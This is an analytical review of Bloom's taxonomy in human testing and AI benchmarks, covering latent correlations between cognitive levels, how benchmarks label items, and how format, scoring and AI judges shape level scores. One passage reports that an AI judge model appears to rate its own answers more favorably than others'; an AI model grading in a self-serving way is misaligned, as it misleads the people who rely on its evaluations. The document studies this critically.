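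Their results fit the earlier mathematics research they collected, in which latent correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 between cognitive domains and from 0.77 to 0.91 between content domains. These ranges overlap considerably, but all five studies that compared the two directly found that content domains separated students better than cognitive domains did.

Large international tests add a complication, because kinds of thinking and topics overlap in their items. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *Overview of Procedures TIMSS 2003 Developmental Project* reports correlations between scores for knowing, applying and reasoning. For the median country in eighth grade, knowing and applying correlated at 0.95, and each correlated with reasoning at 0.81. The reasoning scores were less reliable, which would lower their correlations even if reasoning were not a separate ability. In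 fourth grade, where reliability was more even, reasoning correlated with knowing at 0.85 and with applying at 0.89.

The eighth-grade reasoning items also differed in format and content. Students had to construct an answer for 21 of the 36 reasoning items, but for only 11 of the 65 knowing items. Thirteen of the reasoning items were in algebra and only two were in measurement. Park and Bolt, in *Application of multilevel IRT to investigate cross-national skill profiles on TIMSS 2003*, warn that this kind of overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of content from those of cognitive domain. They also note that the abilities that best distinguish students within a country may not be the ones that best distinguish countries. A correlation among students therefore doesn't rule out a useful profile for a whole group, although Sinharay and colleagues point out that group averages can also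 fail to add information beyond the total score.

### Are the correlations too high?

People who defend separate levels can reasonably object that most of these tests were never meant to separate them. A state that wants one reliable score for English has good reason to drop an item if students who do well on the rest of the test do no better on it than other students. But such an item might measure something else, such as a distinct reasoning ability. Once the state has dropped enough of these items, the test will look unidimensional even if students have several distinct abilities. Wang and Schueler accept that their tests were designed to measure a single ability, so their results are only weak evidence on whether a better test could measure higher-order thinking separately.

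However, designing a test to measure separate abilities doesn't guarantee that it will. Sinharay and colleagues describe a test of digital literacy for which an expert committee identified seven areas of performance. The data showed only one factor, or underlying source of differences between students, and the test makers report only an overall score. The objection also doesn't help someone who wants to use separate scores from an existing test. If the test maker has removed the differences between levels, those scores can't show them.

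Harks and colleagues raise a related problem. Many items mix several kinds of thinking, but the usual models assign each item to just one, which can inflate the correlations. Suppose recall and reasoning are distinct abilities that correlate at 0.5, lower-order items need only recall, and higher-order items draw equally on both. The latent correlation between the two sets of items will then be

(1 + 0.5) ÷ √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.87

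even though the abilities themselves correlate at 0.5. Topics mix less often within a single item, which may be part of the reason they separate better. But even with items designed to avoid mixing, Harks and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between kinds of thinking. They admit that their modeling items still needed some technical knowledge, so the true figure could be lower.

Each level of Bloom's taxonomy is meant to build on the levels below it, so we should expect scores on different levels to be highly correlated. There might still be a separate ability to analyze, but a score on Analyze items would measure it poorly, because much of the score would reflect the lower levels. High correlations are therefore weak evidence that no such ability exists, but stronger evidence that separate scores for each level add little information.

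Clearly different skills are also often highly correlated. Harks and colleagues note that in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, the latent correlation between reading and mathematics was 0.82, the same as between their two kinds of mathematical thinking. Yet a child can learn to read without learning algebra. Reading and mathematics are correlated partly because good schooling and general ability help with both. Madaus and colleagues found that general ability also explained much of the relation between levels. Test-takers that learned in other ways, such as AI models, might show a different pattern of correlations.

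Some results do suggest that levels can matter in their own right. In the German study, boys outscored girls by 0.56 standard deviations in modeling but by only 0.21 in technical competence, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between these two gaps was barely significant (p = 0.047). Boys' lead was about the same in both topics, so this comparison separates the kinds of thinking but not the topics, which is the opposite of what the correlations suggest.

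A Finnish entrance exam for teacher education also yielded separate factors. In *Measuring higher-order cognitive skills with multiple choice questions*, Haataja, Tolvanen and colleagues (2022) sorted the exam's multiple-choice items into lower-order and higher-order using the revised taxonomy, and found four factors. Two represented lower-order and higher-order processing, and the other two represented comprehension of empirical and theoretical items. This shows that a multiple-choice exam can measure more than one thing. But distinct factors can still correlate closely, and two of the four depended on the kind of material as well as the kind of thinking.

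The strongest case for separate scores may be within a single topic. In linear equations, technical and modeling competence correlated at only 0.62. Harks and colleagues estimate that if students answered all 45 items on that topic, the two scores would have reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.74, high enough for each to add information beyond the total score. They also cite earlier research in which ninth graders learned more mathematics from separate feedback on these two competences than from undifferentiated feedback. The separate feedback might have helped simply by giving students something specific to work on, but a teacher could still use a student's two scores in linear equations without assuming that the same strengths carry over to geometry.

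## How do AI benchmarks assign levels, and what do they conclude from them?

AI researchers assign Bloom's levels to existing benchmark questions, to new questions they write for each level, and to individual steps of a model's reasoning. All the projects below use the revised taxonomy, but their conclusions range from a count of missing task types to a claim that models reason in the wrong order.

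### Labeling existing benchmarks

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom’s Taxonomy*, labeled the benchmarks that AI companies had used to present models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3. Some of these are bundles of very different subtasks. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, has one subtask about counting objects and another about spotting sarcasm. Huber and Niklaus gave each subtask its own label, which made 43 tasks in all:

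| Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

So the tasks crowd into the middle of the taxonomy, with almost nothing at the bottom and nothing in the top two levels.

Two annotators with a background in computer science, but none in education, labeled the tasks separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Huber and Niklaus compare these consensus labels with those of four language models, using a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa averaged 0.63 for the level and about 0.3 for the type of knowledge. They take the 0.63 as a sign that the labels are reliable. But it doesn't measure how well the two annotators agreed before their discussion, and a model can make the same mistakes as a person.

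The only Remember task is the counting one. It lists items such as a fish, a bear and a frog, and asks how many animals there are. That takes very little recall, so a model's "Remember" score here measures counting.

Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, used a language model to label individual items from 23 benchmarks. They report that most of the benchmarks concentrate on Remember and Understand, although exam collections such as AGIEval also have a good share of Apply, Analyze and Evaluate items.

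The difference comes partly from what the two teams labeled. Giving a whole task a single label hides any variety within it. Huber and Niklaus acknowledge this problem with MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark whose college biology section mixes simple recall with complex reasoning. MMLU therefore contains many Remember items that a count of tasks would miss.

But the finding that benchmarks are concentrated at the lowest levels also has problems. Zhang and colleagues say that Remember and Understand dominate the mathematics benchmarks, which include GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems. Yet they classify calculating a patient's body mass index from a formula as Apply, and a longer calculation seems to belong at least as high. They also describe a chart that puts mathematics toward the upper end of the cognitive scale.

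Three human experts independently labeled a sample of 800 items, and Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 90% to 97% across five groups of benchmarks. However, they counted two labels as agreeing if they were no more than one level apart. Of the 36 possible pairs of labels, 16 meet that standard, so two judges picking levels at random would agree 44% of the time. If both judges used only Remember and Understand, they would always agree, even if they chose between the two at random. The rule also ignores any confusion between Apply and Analyze, which is where Huber and Niklaus divide lower-order from higher-order thinking.

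Zhang and colleagues mislabel one of their sample items. In it, a teacher designs a new class curriculum to help students get along, and the question asks which role of a teacher this demonstrates. They label the item Create because designing a curriculum is creative, but the teacher in the story does the designing, and the person answering only has to match a description to a term.

### Writing items for each level

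Designers who write new items can choose a level first and then write items for it. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, did this loosely for the software company Atlassian. They listed 14 kinds of task common in the company's work, then sorted them into the six levels. They report no check of the levels by independent judges. Human experts reviewed the benchmark's answers only where an automatic judge had low confidence.

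Analyze, Evaluate and Create have only one task each, so the validity of each level's results depends heavily on whether its task fits. The Analyze task is hallucination detection. Wang and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a model can identify false content when it answers questions about Atlassian's software, but they measure how often the model's own answers contain hallucinations. A model could do badly just because it doesn't know the software, which would make the task closer to a test of recall.

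*Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) is more systematic. Its benchmark, BloomBench, has 7,747 questions about images, in English and Arabic, divided into 106 task types. Recognizing traffic signs comes under Remember, for example, and interpreting charts under Analyze. For each type, a language model proposed scenes and search terms for finding images on the web. It then wrote a question about each image to fit the intended level, and another model turned the question into a four-option multiple-choice item.

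A stronger model audited 969 of the items and flagged 15. Human reviewers confirmed that only those 15 were faulty, which gives a quality rate of 98.45%. This suggests that few items contain errors, but it doesn't measure how often independent judges would choose the same level.

The multiple-choice format is a particular problem at the top level, Create. A Create item might ask a model to pick the best of four endings to a poem. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and regard it as a prerequisite for producing something new. That may be true, but the taxonomy classifies judging finished work against criteria as Evaluate.

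A third project ties level to difficulty from the start. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAME, which turns textbook chapters into multiple-choice questions. One model plans a chain of solution steps and then writes a question that requires them. A model from a different company checks the result, including whether it fits the intended level.

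Each request to the generator specifies a level and a difficulty, and Islam and colleagues chose the permitted combinations with help from GPT-5.2:

| Level | Permitted difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Remember | Easy |
| Understand | Easy, medium |
| Apply | Easy, medium, hard |
| Analyze, Evaluate, Create | Medium, hard |

Under this scheme, nobody can ask for a hard recall question or an easy analysis question. If models did worse on the higher levels, it might only be because the generator had made those questions harder, as instructed.

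The finished benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, but for an unrelated reason. Easy and medium questions did little to separate strong models from weak ones in early trials, so Islam and colleagues kept only hard questions at Apply and above. The remaining 1,854 questions all have the same intended difficulty, which makes it fairer to compare Apply with Create, but no recall questions are left to compare them with.

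Two subject experts, one in machine learning and one in finance, solved a random sample of 202 questions and found three wrong answers. They also found that the questions ranged from easy to hard, even though every request had asked for a hard one, so the model's standard for a hard question was evidently not very precise. Islam and colleagues report checks of correctness, clarity and difficulty, among other things, but not of whether the experts would have assigned the same level.

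### Labeling the steps of a solution

*BloomEval* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assigns a level to each mathematics problem and to each step of its reference solution. It contains 94,602 problems, of which 74,602 came from existing datasets. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other 20,000 at Remember and Create, the levels that had few problems.

Three language models assigned the levels, and this project has the best human check of the six. On a test set of 1,000 problems that experts had labeled, the average kappa between models and experts was 0.81. For the rest, what happened next depended on whether the three models agreed:

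| The three models | How the label was settled | Labels that experts changed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agreed | Accepted | Under 1.5% |
| Two agreed | Majority label | 7.2% |
| All differed | A stronger model, then an expert | 33.4% |

The correction rates are weaker evidence than the kappa, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label may simply let it stand.

A problem can also be flawed even when its label is good. One of the Create problems that Duan and colleagues use as an illustration asks for a proof of a false claim, that any polygon with six or more sides can be divided into exactly three pentagons. Every corner of the polygon has to be a corner of at least one piece, and three pentagons have only 15 corners in total, so a polygon with 16 sides can't be divided this way.

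The reference solutions climb the taxonomy in order. The instructions tell the model to break each solution into steps from lower levels to higher ones, stopping at the level of the problem. The solution to an Apply problem therefore goes from Remember to Understand to Apply. Duan and colleagues then look for three departures from this pattern in the solutions of 14 models:

| Defect | Meaning | Rate in correct answers | Rate in wrong answers |
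| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchy break | The solution never reaches the problem's level | 7–16% | 25–44% |
| Hierarchy jump | The solution skips a level on the way up | 5–25% | 7–14% |
| Overthinking | The solution goes above the problem's level | 6–12% | 22–35% |

The benchmarks conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In one example, Grok 3 correctly proves that a convex polygon can be divided into triangles, but goes straight from an Understand step to an Analyze step. This counts as a jump because it skips the Apply step.

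Calling that a defect assumes that the hierarchy is real. Duan and colleagues cite the 1973 study by Madaus, Woods and Nuttall as showing that people must master lower levels before higher ones, but the study found that the levels branch and that the links between them depended heavily on general ability. Even if the hierarchy were real, it would describe which abilities a person needs, not which steps they have to write down. For example, a mathematician who has mastered a technique doesn't need to give it a separate line in every proof.

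For 12 of the 14 models, jumps were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. With OpenAI's o3, they occurred in 21.5% of correct answers and 11.8% of wrong ones. This doesn't show that jumping helps, since a wrong solution that stops early has fewer levels to skip, but it counts against using jumps as a sign of bad reasoning. Breaks and overthinking were more common in wrong answers for every model. This is less surprising, because a solution that stops short or wanders off would probably look bad under any scheme.

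Some jumps may also come from the labeling rules. When a step involves several operations, Duan and colleagues give it the highest level. If a model calculates something and draws an inference from it in the same step, the step is labeled Analyze and the Apply part is not recorded. Another model could write the same reasoning as two steps and have no jump.

### How well do language models assign levels?

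Models now do most of this labeling, so it matters how well they do it. Huber and Niklaus trained a small classifier on more than 21,000 learning objectives that already had levels. On objectives it hadn't seen, it had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.92. But on the benchmark tasks, its agreement with people and with larger models was never above 0.04, roughly what chance would produce.

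Huber and Niklaus think this happened because learning objectives are abstract and benchmark tasks are concrete. That seems right, and a difference in verbs may be part of the reason. Objectives usually start with a verb like "explain" or "design", whereas many test questions have no such verb. A classifier that had mostly learned the verbs would fail in this way, although the result doesn't prove that this one had.

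Large models do better than that, but not reliably. Duan and colleagues asked 14 of them to predict the levels of 1,000 problems spread evenly across the taxonomy. When the models saw only the problem, their average accuracy ranged from 30% to 48%, compared with 17% for random guessing. It rose to 42–58% when they also saw the steps of the reference solution, without the labels.

In the published examples, the number of steps matches the level, with one for a Remember problem, four for Analyze and six for Create. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a model could have got nearly everything right by counting the steps.

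These scores are hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.81, which corresponds to about 84% exact agreement on the experts' test set. One of the three annotators behind that figure was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than most of those that later scored so badly. The most likely explanation is that the annotators' instructions included worked examples and detailed guidance, so they could learn this team's own rules, as trained human coders do. The lower scores may also partly reflect disagreement among models, because models had assigned most of the labels used as correct answers.

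The best evidence that the labels depend heavily on verbs comes from an experiment with Grok 3. Duan and colleagues normally supply a list of verbs for each level, such as "calculate" for Apply and "justify" for Evaluate. When they removed the list, agreement between the levels in Grok 3's solutions and those in the reference solutions fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.42. The reference solutions take their verbs from the same list, so using it will raise agreement whether or not the verbs reflect anything about thinking. The drop therefore doesn't prove the list's value, though Duan and colleagues think it does.

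There are reasons to doubt this. The list draws on Stanny's review, which showed how much such lists disagree. The guidance from Duan and colleagues is also inconsistent. It gives verifying that x = 3 satisfies an equation as an example of Evaluate, but substituting a number to check whether it is a root as an example of Understand, three levels away, although the two operations are the same. A cleaner way to test whether models rely on verbs would be to change the verb in a question without changing the task, then check whether the label changes.

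### What designers conclude from the scores

Most of these projects also use the levels to diagnose models. Huber and Niklaus say that the levels show which kinds of thinking models excel at, and Wang and colleagues want to use them to find gaps and guide further training.

The Atlassian results show how easily such a diagnosis can mislead. The models scored at most 0.20 on the two Remember tasks and between 0.84 and 0.97 on the Create task. This doesn't show that they are better at creating than remembering, because the Remember scores measure whether an answer is correct, while the Create scores measure whether a text is coherent, and a coherent text can be wrong. The Remember tasks also cover things like Atlassian's internal acronyms, which the models had probably never seen. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack company knowledge and need training on company data. That conclusion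 follows from the scores on those tasks and doesn't depend on the levels assigned to them.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that leading models understand images well but "struggle substantially with factual recall and creative synthesis". The evidence for this is weak when the models simply answer the questions. Gemma 4 31B, the best of them overall, got 88% of the Remember items right in English, 93% of the Understand items and 86% of the Create items.

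The large weakness in recall appears only under a second scoring method, which ignores the model's stated answer and picks the option with the words to which the model assigns the highest average probability. Gemma 3 27B scored 14% on Remember by this method, but 86% when it answered normally. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and a result so far below that suggests that the method favors certain wrong options, perhaps because of their length or wording. Abootorabi and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because the method affects some models much more than others, but a scoring artifact could easily affect models unequally too.

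Some designers go on to rank the abilities themselves. Huber and Niklaus found that GPT-4 averaged 0.76 on Analyze tasks and 0.89 or more on each of the lower levels. They infer that models may be weak at higher-order thinking. But GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku all did better on Apply than on Understand, so the scores don't fall steadily as the level rises. All three models are also long out of date.

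Zhang and colleagues tested whether the levels could guide training by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different sets of instructions. Higher-order instructions raised its score on Analyze items from 76% to 82% and on Evaluate items from 68% to 72%, while lower-order instructions gave the best result on Understand items. These results offer some support for training by level, but combining instructions from all the levels made the model worse at every level than it had been without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mixture introduced noise. The quality of the particular instructions may also have mattered more than their levels.

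### The case for a checklist

Benchmark builders tend to write questions that are easy to score, and a list of kinds of thinking can remind them what they've left out. This is the best defense of Bloom's taxonomy in AI evaluation, because it doesn't depend on the taxonomy's categories being ordered or corresponding to distinct abilities.

Abootorabi and colleagues had a model sort 1,080 items from MMMU, an established benchmark of questions about images, into their own categories. Two thirds of the items were classified as Analyze, and less than 1.1% as Evaluate or Create. Forty-five of the 106 task types, including detecting toxic content and resolving ambiguity, had no items. MMMU therefore won't help someone choose a model to moderate images, whether or not Evaluate belongs above Analyze.

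Most of the useful information here comes from the task types, though. If a benchmark has no items on toxic content, its designer knows what to write next, but thousands of quite different questions would fill a gap in Evaluate items. Islam and colleagues measure FLAME's coverage by how evenly the questions are spread over the topics in their textbooks, without relying on the levels.

It also isn't clear that the labels are good enough to show where the gaps are. Zhang and colleagues report that Remember and Understand dominate mathematics benchmarks. Duan and colleagues found that Remember made up less than 10% of their original collection, which includes two of the same benchmarks. Both findings could be true if nearly all the rest were Understand, but Duan and colleagues don't describe a shortage of the middle levels. A benchmark designer would write more hard problems or more recall questions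 depending on which team they trusted.

A checklist of levels doesn't determine how many items each level should have. Zhang and colleagues score benchmarks by how evenly they cover the categories, and describe uneven ones as misaligned with human cognition. But nothing about human cognition implies that a sixth of all questions should test Create. TIMSS deliberately gives its three domains unequal shares of testing time. BloomBench was designed for full coverage, and 59% of its items are in Remember and Understand.

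Create is the hardest gap to fill because, as Huber and Niklaus explain, there is no perfect score for a story or a piece of advice. Existing benchmarks therefore usually compare a model's work with that of other models or people. BloomBench avoids this problem by offering four options, but its Create questions then test judgment rather than creation. BloomBench would still count as covering Create on a checklist of levels, so the only way to know whether a benchmark tests creative work is to read its questions.

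## Do AI models score lower on higher-level tasks?

AI models often score lower on tasks that a benchmark places at a higher level. In *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025), for example, DeepSeek-V3 got 91.1% of the lower-order questions right on a computer networking exam, but only 79.0% of the higher-order ones. It also did worse on the higher-order questions of a second exam, but there were only 15 of them, and it missed five.

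Questions at different levels usually differ in other ways, such as the form of the answer and how the benchmark scores it. These may partly explain the results that led Huber and Niklaus to conclude that analysis is harder than recall for GPT-4. A few recent benchmarks make it possible to check how much the differences matter.

### A steep fall in medicine

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, report one of the steepest falls. Their medical benchmark has three levels, modeled on the stages of a doctor's training:

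- *Low level.* 3,611 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.
- *Middle level.* The same questions in three new forms. The model judges whether a statement is true, checks a proposed answer and corrects it if necessary, or decides whether the right answer is among the options at all.
- *High level.* 2,176 hospital records covering 42 diseases. The model orders examinations one after another, reads the results and makes a diagnosis.

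The scores are corrected for guessing, so 0 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 71% at the low level, 49% at the middle level and 19% at the high level, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 72%, 42% and 19%. Both models are now well out of date. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better at every level, but its scores still fell from 82% to 66% to 27%.

Zhou and colleagues also gave a sample of 100 items to four clinicians, who got 69% right at the low level, 54% at the middle level and 24% at the high level. Zhou and colleagues treat this as support for the levels. However, the clinicians faced the same changes in format as the models, which could have lowered their scores too.

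The results for individual tasks suggest that format and scoring matter a great deal. These are the averages for six models, the best from each of the six families they tested:

| Level | What the model has to do | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Pick the right option | 63% |
| Middle | Check a proposed answer and correct it if it's wrong | 59% |
| Middle | Judge whether a statement is true | 48% |
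| Middle | Say whether the right answer is among the options | 15% |
| High | Diagnose the patient | 42% |
| High | Diagnose the patient, with credit reduced for missed examinations | 16% |

More than half of the drop from the low level to the middle level comes from one task, in which the model has to judge whether the right answer is among the options. Without that task, the middle-level average would be 53% instead of 41%. A model that always assumed the right answer was there would score 0 on it after the correction for guessing, however much medicine it knew.

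The drop in scores from the middle level to the high level depends on a scoring rule. A correct diagnosis earns credit in proportion to the share of the examinations in the patient's record that the model ordered, so a model that orders 30% of them earns 0.3 points. Zhou and colleagues chose this rule because missing an important examination can harm a patient, which is a good reason to measure missed examinations. But if we count only the diagnosis, the high-level average is 42%, about the same as at the middle level.

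### What else changes with the level

Guessing alone can make scores fall steadily from one level to the next. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers at every level and guesses blindly at the rest. It will score 80% on true/false items, 70% on items with four options and 60% on items that ask for free text. If a benchmark used these formats for three successive levels, the model's score would drop by 10 points per level, even though it knew the same share of the answers at each.

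A strict scoring rule can do the same. Some benchmarks use items with several right options and give credit only for the exact set. If an item has four options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole set right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Correcting for guessing doesn't remove this effect.

Levels can also differ in where their questions come from. For *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model label 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks by how much they require the test-taker to apply knowledge. Three Korean models got 88.5% right when the question spelled out how a rule fits the case, but 60.0% when several rules competed. However, 73% of the questions with competing rules came from professional licensing exams, which supplied at most a third of the questions at any other level. Kim and colleagues therefore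 warn that the gap may come from the questions' subject matter.

### Four questions from each passage

The most thorough attempt to separate these effects is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, a different team from the one that built the Atlassian benchmark. They collected 12,151 passages from textbooks, technical standards and research papers in seven industries, including aerospace, metallurgy and electric power. An AI model, Qwen-Plus, then wrote one question per level from each passage. Automatic checks and human reviewers removed 11% of the questions, which left 43,282. These are the average scores of 18 models:

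| Level | Format and scoring | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Memory | One right option | 0.70 |
| 2. Comprehension | One right option | 0.78 |
| 3. Reasoning | Several right options, with credit only for the exact set | 0.51 |
| 4. Engineering application | Free text, which an AI judge rates from 1 to 10 | 0.69 |

On the 9,554 passages that kept a question at all four levels, the averages were almost the same as on the full benchmark, so differences in the source passages don't explain this pattern. But the levels still differ in format and scoring. The application score is an average rating divided by 10, while the other scores are shares of right answers.

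Wang and colleagues therefore made two smaller sets, each with 350 items per level. The first set has only single-choice items. They turned each reasoning item into a choice among four sets of statements, and gave each application item one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The second set has only free-text items. Two AI judges, Qwen-Plus and GPT-6 Sol, graded the free-text answers under two rules. One rule allows partial credit, while the other gives credit only if the answer covers every key point in the reference answer and contradicts none of them.

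| Format and grading | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-choice | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.97 and 0.99 (two models) |
| Free text, partial credit, Qwen-Plus as judge | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Free text, partial credit, GPT-6 Sol as judge | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Free text, all or nothing, Qwen-Plus as judge | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.18 (one model) |
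| Free text, all or nothing, GPT-6 Sol as judge | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.14 | – |

The single-choice scores average 12 models and the free-text scores 10, so the comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows.

### How scoring reorders the levels

Application is by far the easiest level in the single-choice set, probably more because of the wrong options, which another AI model wrote, than because of the engineering itself. Two models that get 97% and 99% of a set of multiple-choice items right may simply be able to rule out the wrong options.

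When answers are free text and graded with partial credit, where application ranks among the task levels depends on which model is the judge. With Qwen-Plus, application scores highest for all ten models. GPT-6 Sol gives scores so much lower that application beats comprehension for only three of the nine models compared. Qwen-Plus also gives higher scores than GPT-6 Sol on the full benchmark, by an average of 0.14.

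Neither judge is clearly right. Three human experts scored 50 of the answers, and their average was 0.09 below Qwen-Plus's and 0.06 above GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol's ranking of the answers was closer to the experts', but it also seems to favor its own answers. The difference between its scores and Qwen-Plus's (GPT-6 Sol minus Qwen-Plus) was 0.20 higher for its own answers than for those of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

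The choice of judge also affects comparisons of how far different models' scores fall. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the gap between a model's scores on the first two levels and its scores on the last two. GPT-5 has the smallest gap when Qwen-Plus judges the application answers, but GPT-6 Sol has the smallest when it judges them itself. If we leave out the application answers, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, has the smallest gap. Its scores have little room to fall, since it gets only about half of the memory and comprehension items right.

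The all-or-nothing rule reverses the order of memory and comprehension. Reference answers get longer as the level rises, so higher-level answers have more points to cover, and scores would fall even if the model were equally good at every point. For example, a model that gets each point right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get full credit for 80% of one-point answers, 64% of two-point answers and 51% of three-point answers.

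Partial credit can inflate scores, though. Wang and colleagues rescored the original reasoning items with F1, which balances the share of chosen options that are right against the share of right options that the model chose. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.85, and 17 of the 18 models scored higher on reasoning than on comprehension. But in a sample of 100 reasoning items, nearly all had two or three right options out of four. A model that selected every option in that sample without reading the items would average an F1 of 0.77, while blind guessing on the comprehension items would score 0.25. Neither the F1 scores nor the exact-match scores can therefore show whether reasoning is easier or harder for models than comprehension.

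### The gap that survived

Wang and colleagues found that models scored lower on reasoning than on comprehension in 51 of 52 comparisons that held format and scoring constant. The comparisons covered 12 models on the single-choice set and ten on the free-text set under each of four combinations of judge and rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that having to integrate several pieces of knowledge lowers performance.

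That's a reasonable conclusion, but 51 out of 52 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the comparisons use only two sets of items. If the reasoning items in a set happened to ask about more obscure facts, every model would do worse on them, under every judge. With 350 items per level, this is unlikely to explain the whole 11-point gap in the single-choice set. The gap with free text and partial credit is only about 4 points, so it's less certain.

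The single-choice version also doesn't fully remove the strict scoring. Each wrong option leaves out one correct statement, adds an incorrect one, or swaps one for the other, so a model still has to judge several statements correctly to pick the right set. Reasoning items may be harder mainly because they contain more things to get wrong, which fits the much smaller gap under partial credit.

Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in a better-controlled comparison. From the same source question, they generated new multiple-choice questions that used the same knowledge in two ways. In one kind, the model has to judge whether a case meets the condition of a single rule. In the other, two or more rules compete and the model has to decide which one governs the case. Thirty source questions led to both kinds:

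| Model | One rule | Competing rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 | 77% | 58% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65% | 57% |
| A.X K1 | 52% | 22% |
| K-EXAONE | 47% | 40% |
| Solar Open | 38% | 23% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 33% | 20% |

Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap. When Kim and colleagues supplied the relevant facts in the prompt, seven of the eight models got at least 83% of all the one-rule questions right, but accuracy on questions with competing rules was still as low as 63%. The matched comparison is small, with about 40 questions of each kind. The researchers also kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had answered incorrectly, so the set may reflect that model's weaknesses. The strongest model showed no gap, which suggests that the effect may shrink as models improve.

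Current models do score much lower at higher levels on some tasks where each level adds a step. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests whether models can follow beliefs about other people's beliefs. A first-order question asks what Anna believes, and a fourth-order question might ask what Anna believes that Ben believes that Carla believes that David believes. The average score for four leading models fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. Bloom's levels don't each add a step in this way, so there's no particular reason to expect scores to fall as regularly from one level to the next.

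Wang and colleagues write, "We do not order these levels by difficulty." They say an item's difficulty for a model depends on the specific knowledge it tests, and they treat the level scores as a profile of different demands. This is sensible, because their data don't even settle whether memory is easier than comprehension. In the single-choice set, comprehension was easier for 11 of the 12 models, while under the all-or-nothing rule, memory was easier for all ten.

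### When analysis comes out easier than recall

Some of the largest reversals appear in a benchmark built from professional guidelines. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) takes recommended practices from a teaching book, the American dietary guidelines and a handbook on recovering from a stroke. For each practice, an AI model wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow it. For example, a teacher might take weeks to return graded work. The model being tested must identify the missing practice from four or five options.

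Each scenario has a version at four of Bloom's levels. The scenario and the correct practice stay the same, and only the wording of the question and the options changes:

| Level | Question | Form of the options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember | Which practice is violated? | A plain description of each practice |
| Understand | Which practice best explains the problem? | A cause and its effect |
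| Apply | Which practice should the person use next time? | An action to take |
| Analyze | Which practice fits best compared to the others? | The pros and cons of each practice |

Chen and colleagues tested eight models on 600 scenarios in each field. Averaged over the models, the scores are:

| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | 62% | 56% | 49% | 74% |
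| Diet | 67% | 56% | 62% | 58% |
| Caregiving | 67% | 73% | 72% | 81% |

Analyze was the easiest level in teaching and caregiving, but not in diet. In teaching, DeepSeek-V3 got 90% of the Analyze items right and 70% of the Remember items, although both sets used the same scenarios.

The Remember items test something closer to Application than to recall in Bloom's sense, because a model has to match an unfamiliar story to a general principle to see which practice a teacher has neglected. The Analyze items require much the same thing, but their options give more information about each practice, which may help a model find the match. The scores therefore don't show that these models are better at analysis than at recall. Only the wording differs between the levels, so it must cause the gaps, whether or not it changes how a model thinks.

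Other studies have found reversals or no clear order. *Assessing LLMs for Front-end Software Architecture Knowledge* (2025) reports that a model scored 83% on Remember and 100% on both Analyze and Create. But each level had at most seven questions, so the difference is about one question. *CogMath* (2025) divides mathematical problem solving into three stages. Weak models did worst at the first, understanding the problem, while stronger models such as GPT-4 had the most trouble at the second.

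The simplest reason recall can lag is that nobody can work out an arbitrary fact. Among the memory items in IndustrialKnowEval, those with a specific number as the answer are the hardest kind for all 18 models. GPT-6 Sol gets 26% of these wrong, compared with 4% to 7% of the other kinds. Their share of the memory items ranges from 8% in electric power to 43% in metallurgy, so the recall score depends on which facts are tested, as it does in human exams.

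Models also can't recall what their training data barely covered. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on the culture of the Hakka, a Chinese minority community. On recall, a Gemini 2.5 model scored 76.6% by itself and 96.7% when it could retrieve relevant documents. Retrieval helped less with creative tasks. Low recall scores of this kind reflect gaps in the training data, which a search tool may fill.

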